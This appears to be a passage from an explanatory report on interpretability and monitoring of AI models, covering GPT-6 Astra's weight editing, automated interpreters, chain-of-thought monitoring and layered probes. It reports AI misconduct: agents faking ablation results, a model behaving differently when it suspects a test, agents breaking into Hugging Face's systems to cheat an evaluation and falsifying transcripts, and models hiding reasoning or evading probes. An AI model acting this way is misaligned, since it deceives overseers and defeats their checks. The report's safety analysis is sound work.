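GPT-4 also had to work with the passages the researchers gave it, while an agent can gather its own evidence. To test whether a neuron responds to text about Colorado, an agent can write a sentence about Denver, run the model and check whether the neuron activates. If it doesn't, the agent can revise its hypothesis and try again. It can also switch the neuron off and see what changes. Goodfire's agent-written descriptions, covered in the section on individual neurons, came from experiments like these.

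### What GPT-6 Astra read from raw weights

In November 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and gave a language model the weights themselves. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network was for "just by looking at the raw weights", and could repair or write networks without training. The group calls this weight-space programming.

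In the first experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small network as text and had to name the game the network had learned to play. It had no tools and could not run the network. It named all four games correctly: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It also identified the shapes that three small image generators drew.

Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the game networks were unusually easy to read. Each network sees a 10-by-10 grid through five channels, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and its first layer has 32 units. About 93% of the weights (10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000) therefore attach directly to a labelled square of the grid. Goedecke used three lines of Python to combine the 32 weights for each square into a single strength, then plotted the result. In Breakout, the strong squares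 for the agent form a line along the bottom, where the paddle is. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from these pictures, and regards Astra's feat as remarkable mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research.

A much smaller open-weight model can do some of the same arithmetic. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the published prompts to a compressed 17-gigabyte copy of Qwen. It recognised Pac-Man in 46 minutes, Breakout in 52 and Pong in 65, with stated confidence between 72% and 88%. It had not finished Freeway when Willison published. These results come from one run per game, but the prompts are public and anyone with a good laptop can repeat the test. Outsiders therefore don't need a closed model for this task, and they can examine the weights of the interpreting model as well as those of the model it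 interprets.

It is harder to tell whether the ability extends to language models, whose weights mostly don't correspond to anything labeled. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the evidence by strength. In three small language models that predict text letter by letter, Astra picked out exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text. This result is solid because the researchers had measured those heads separately. But Astra used Python and an already published method for finding such heads.

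In the experiment closest to an audit, Astra had to identify which of two versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Astra failed in all four attempts when it used only the weights. It chose correctly for all three pairs once it could see attention patterns on texts it had picked, but random guessing would do that one time in eight. Kimi K3 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as this Gemma model.

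### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

The headline result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba that tends to repeat the same few lines when it reasons at length. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33% and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

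*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing one example of productive reasoning and one of reasoning that looped. It ran Qwen on all eight texts and subtracted the average residual-stream vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a "loop direction", u.

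Astra then changed the vector w that a neuron writes to the residual stream:

new w = w − 6 × (u · w) × u

If a neuron's vector contributes 2 along the loop direction, it contributes 2 − 6 × 2 = −10 after the edit, so whenever the neuron would have pushed the model towards looping, it now pushes the model away. Astra did this to 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

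Barry notes that during the search, an edit along the loop direction raised accuracy on practice problems from 9% to between 33% and 55%, while a similar edit along a random direction raised it only to 12.5%. This meets the standard of use but doesn't explain why Qwen starts to loop.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT post presents two different techniques as one. Astra worked from raw numbers, without tools, only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every real language model, it wrote Python programs, and for Qwen it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. A reader of only the post's summary could easily think that Astra had found Qwen's fault by reading 800 million numbers. Honnibal is right, and the distinction matters for the gap because the first technique would be a new way of understanding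 networks, while the second is an AI agent doing known interpretability work.

Goedecke expands on the second point about Qwen. A competent human researcher would try contrasting two sets of texts, finding the direction that separates them and trimming the weights that write it, and people already remove refusals from open-weight models in much the same way. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is mathematically a special case of activation steering. They also note that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra did not have to discover it. But they credit Astra for writing its own short examples, which worked substantially better in their tests than Qwen's real output.

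Barry then took the language model out of most of the process. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing, by trial and error, which neurons to edit and by how much. Barry posed the same choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which took about a minute to solve. The solution had to push strongly on looping tokens, barely touch productive ones and change as little as possible. One version kept Astra's loop direction, while the other built a direction from Qwen's own output using a simple repetition detector. Both kept the two layers Astra had chosen.

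| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, simple direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The table also shows that Astra's result holds up when someone else runs the test. But the gain is less useful than it sounds, because the edit recovered an ability that anyone could get by changing a setting. Qwen's developers ship the model with its long reasoning mode off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% with that mode on. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could raise the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

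There was also only one run for each amount of access. Maier points out that the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1% with 25 batches instead of 50, so a second run with 50 might have gone quite differently.

### The case that automation closes the gap

The argument is that a shortage of people is the main limit on interpretability. If understanding a model takes millions of small investigations, a workforce of agents that costs a few dollars an hour removes that limit. Each new generation of models also provides better investigators, so interpretability should speed up along with capabilities instead of falling further behind.

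*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated progress on interpretability is likely because a program can check many of the results, which isn't true of most other AI safety work. If an agent proposes a hundred wrong descriptions of a neuron, it does little harm as long as a test rejects them. It also accepts that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective.

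The Qwen episode supports this argument better than its critics acknowledge. In about ten hours, Astra did work that a competent researcher might do, and anyone could check its account of the loops by running the edited model. Maier reports that the MIT group released every prompt, reply and piece of code, and that a Hugging Face engineer rebuilt the edited model from the logs. If many agents can do research of this quality, it hardly matters that none of it is superhuman.

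But faster work doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. The number of neurons needed per token has risen up to twentyfold within one family of models, and a full set of tools for a new model still takes months to appear, if it appears at all. The auditing agents in the previous section often failed to use the evidence they had, so speed was not what held them back.

### The case that it moves the problem

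The opposing argument is that an automated interpreter is itself a model that nobody fully understands, so accepting its account of Kimi K3 leaves open whether the interpreter is reliable.

Some direct evidence supports the worry. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a system that checks automated interpretability research for whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same result when repeated, and whether the finding extends to new cases. Some agents claimed to have done ablation studies when the code showed that they had not. A checker that reads the code can catch this, but the checker is also an agent, and the speaker concedes that there are no good tools yet for evaluating such checkers.

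An interpreter's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its conclusions either. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the colour values of an image as a long list of numbers, without the picture's width or height, and told it to use no tools except to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that the image was the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the width to 94 pixels. Working out where each row begins takes a lot of calculation, and Eam and Skye are concerned that models like Astra can do so much of it where nobody can monitor it. These were only a couple of informal trials with a familiar picture, but they suggest that an interpreter could reach other conclusions without writing down the steps.

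People could check a sample of the interpreter's work, and for honest mistakes this is cheap. Suppose agents label all 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B and get 3% wrong. A person who checks 400 labels at random will find about 12 errors and can conclude that the true rate is probably between 1 and 5%. But suppose instead that only 20 labels are wrong, and that they belong to the neurons behind a hidden behaviour. The chance that the sample includes even one of them is:

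400 × 20 ÷ 3,300,000 ≈ 0.24%

Sampling measures the interpreter's average error rate, but it gives almost no information about rare errors in the places that matter most, whether accidental or deliberate.

Another safeguard is to require explanations that help people notice mistakes. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, uses the example of a family doctor relying on a model's prediction. It proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets the doctor notice when the model is wrong, and says the aim is not to persuade the doctor that the model is right. This is a good test for a single prediction in a field the user knows well. It is harder to apply to a claim about a neuron in layer 40, because no one has an independent idea of what the right answer would look like.

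How much we need to trust an automated interpreter therefore depends on what it reports. Anyone can test a repair by running the repaired model, or a description by checking whether it predicts activations on new text. A report that a search found nothing dangerous can't be tested this directly. The best available check is still to plant behaviours in copies of the model and see whether the interpreter finds them, but a capable interpreter might recognise the copies as a test and search them more carefully than it searched the original.

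## Deciding how far to rely on a partly understood model

A company that wants to use Kimi K3 next month can't wait until someone understands it completely, so it has to decide what the available readings are good enough for. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about how much time is left.

### A race with a deadline

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought that AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable to know nothing about how they worked. He argued that behaviour alone would be poor evidence because a deceptive model can still behave well, and compared relying on it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking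 them. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the essay, Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he expected the systems that worried him well before then. He answered that the race is not all-or-nothing, since every advance lets researchers find more problems. He also proposed effective export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years over China and let them use part of that time for interpretability. The lead that CAISI measured with DeepSeek V4 Pro was already shorter, at about eight months.

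With 2027 weeks away, Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider its monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### How much understanding is enough

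In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete understanding of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of reverse engineering, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first.

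Its main example is a test of the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the test in more detail. Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between its activations when it was told that a scenario was fictional and when it was told that the scenario was real. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

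Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, they did no better than the simple directions. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda concluded that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

The example shows that a partial reading of a model can expose a misleading test result without providing the correct one. Someone deciding whether to use Sonnet 4.5 would have reason to distrust the zero result, but still wouldn't know how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Most of the steering settings produced misbehaviour in 0 to 5% of scenarios, so the measured rate depends on the setting. The reason for the change is also unclear. Henry reports that Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that the model was not scheming.

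Measurable tasks can also reward the wrong thing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it explicitly thinks "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that planning for impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

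*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that methods for looking inside models have to compete with simpler methods that don't, so researchers keep working on whichever methods perform best, whether or not they produce understanding. This is a fair warning to people who fund research, but it matters less to someone choosing a monitor this year, who has no reason to prefer a method that performs worse than a simpler one.

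Leo Gao (2025) gave the best-known defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which presents a personal view and not OpenAI's. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a confusing and misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future models will probably be very different from current ones.

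Gao's evidence of progress comes from sparse models, which OpenAI trained with few connections. The GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary sentences has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. But Gao concedes that every existing method still scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests. Gao hopes the next milestone will be an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is almost 24,000 times as large.

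One commenter replies that nobody could ever fully understand a large model, because models learn so much detail about the world. Even someone with unlimited time to answer a single question would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter asks how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if its defenders settle for strong but incomplete arguments.

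That reply is a good argument against requiring complete understanding before using a model. It is a weaker answer to Gao's point about future models, and the same commenter agrees that much of the ambitious work is more likely to carry over to them. Another comment adds a reason to continue that work. If developers train a model to pass a monitor's checks, the model may learn to hide whatever the monitor detects. If they knew what caused a problem, they could fix the cause instead.

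### When models stop writing their reasoning down

Sceptics would rather test behaviour, and the auditing results give them good reason, since asking better questions usually helped more than access to a model's internals. Behaviour is also what affects users. The best counterargument is the Sonnet 4.5 result, because there the behavioural test itself failed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off before the release, but they had no tool for tracing the feeling to a cause. Goodfire sells such tools, and it is unknown whether they would have worked in that case.

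Most developers also monitor a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. It began to look more fragile in 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In September, Marcus (2026) criticised OpenAI in *Red Alert* over a news report that it was exploring a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

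These are all closed models, but anyone can run a rough version of the same check on an open-weight model by preventing it from writing out its reasoning and seeing which problems it still solves. The written reasoning is most likely to be informative on problems the model solves only when it can write that reasoning out.

An incident in July 2026 shows the value and limits of monitoring written reasoning. Hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI said its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated,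 and it could not rule out forgeries good enough to escape detection.

Henry found no sign in either organisation's account that anyone had examined the main model's activations. By the time of the investigation, the model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. After an incident with an open-weight model, investigators who had the logs could themselves run the same text through the same weights and examine the activations.

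Lindsey cites incidents like this among the reasons for the change in Anthropic's priorities. The team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such behaviour often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If models write down less of their reasoning, developers need other ways to catch problems as they happen.

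The team at Anthropic has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to translate its internal states into text. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on these translation tools, though Lindsey does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's judgement is probably the most informative available, because the team has full access to its models and would like the monitors to work. Teams that study open-weight models have similar access to activations but usually far less computing power, so there is little reason to expect their monitors to be more reliable.

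A monitor can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Nanda, whom Henry quotes, argues that a method based on internal states adds value if it has some signal and its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no safeguard can be completely sound if it depends on reading a model's written reasoning or on probing for concepts that people have named. He therefore recommends isolating models as well. One way to do this is taint tracking, which labels any data the model produces and prevents that data from influencing specified parts of a computer system, whether or not anyone understands the model.

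### What an alarm is worth

A hypothetical company runs an open-weight model and monitors its internal states. Of every million conversations, 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

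Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 1 in 112, so the company would be wrong to ban every user whose conversation sets off the monitor. The alarms are still useful because they reduce the number of conversations to check from a million to about 10,000, and those include nine out of ten of the harmful ones.

The absence of a flag is also informative. Without a monitor, the chance that a given conversation is harmful is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the chance falls to 10 in 989,911, or about 1 in 99,000. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm, since ten missed insults are tolerable but ten missed attempts to build a weapon may not be.

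At five minutes per alarm, people would need about 840 hours to check all 10,089. A second monitor can reduce this work. Suppose a language model reads the flagged conversations, is as accurate as the first monitor, and makes errors independently of the first. It would pass on 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, which people could check in about 15 hours. But the company would miss 19 harmful conversations instead of 10.

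The saving depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If chemistry homework confuses both, the second might pass on 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%. People would then receive about 2,000 false alarms along with the 81 real ones.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this general kind for the company's internal use of its models. Probes on activations come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. Probes suit the first stage because they take little computation. For each token, a linear probe on one layer of Kimi K3 needs 7,168 multiplications, while the model itself uses 104 billion parameters, so the probe adds about one part in 15 million to the computation.

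The example assumes that the monitor keeps catching 90% of harmful conversations. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although the attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. If the company's monitor caught none of the 100 harmful conversations but still raised its false alarms, a conversation it didn't flag would have about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being harmful. That is slightly worse than with no monitor, and the company's dashboard would not show the change. The company therefore has to keep testing the monitor with harmful conversations it creates itself, including new kinds.

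### After the weights are public

A company cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so the evidence at the time of publication has to cover uses and methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet. An audit that would justify a limited trial of a closed model, which the company can still withdraw, may be too weak to justify publishing weights.

Permanence also helps interpretability, because a downloaded model stays the same until someone changes the file. Users can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with that of the version researchers studied. If the codes match, the findings apply to the user's copy, and other researchers can still check those findings years later. A closed provider may replace a model at any time, and people outside the company may not know whether an earlier finding still applies.

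Findings about a model are no longer guaranteed to hold once someone fine-tunes it. Labels for neurons often remain accurate after fine-tuning, but an average over many neurons is weak evidence about the few that a particular monitor depends on. A probe for harmful requests might fail on a fine-tuned derivative because fine-tuning moved the relevant direction, or because someone trained the derivative to evade probes. Anyone who adopts a derivative should treat earlier findings as hypotheses and test the monitor again on labelled examples.

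Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can add their own monitors. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines, for example, can train a probe for the mistakes it cares about, whereas customers of a closed model have to accept the provider's monitoring. Henry suggests that those customers could partly make up for this by running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its internal states. This might flag a dangerous request, but it can't show how the closed model will respond.

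A company that hosts an open-weight model can make it safer for its customers and staff by monitoring it, but this does little to prevent deliberate misuse elsewhere. Someone who wants to misuse K3 and can afford the hardware will run it without a monitor. They can also build probes on their own copy and practise evading them before attacking a host, so hosts have good reason to keep the details of their probes secret.

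### What policy documents ask for

The policy proposals of 2025 mostly called for research and openness. Amodei wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making such tests compulsory because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, recommended a government research programme on interpretability and encouraged the release of open-weight models. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning.

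By late 2026 some of the requests were much stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) argued that people need to be able to tell what AI systems are doing and intervene when necessary. It also warned that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Requiring developers to measure and report how often their monitors fail would therefore last longer than a law requiring a particular technique, which could soon be out of date.

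Rules requiring disclosure and outside testing can work as well for open-weight models as for closed ones if they apply before the weights are published. After publication, a duty that falls only on the original developer doesn't cover the people who modify and host copies. Moonshot launched K3 eleven days before releasing its weights, and a serious finding by outside testers during that time could still have led it to delay or cancel the release.
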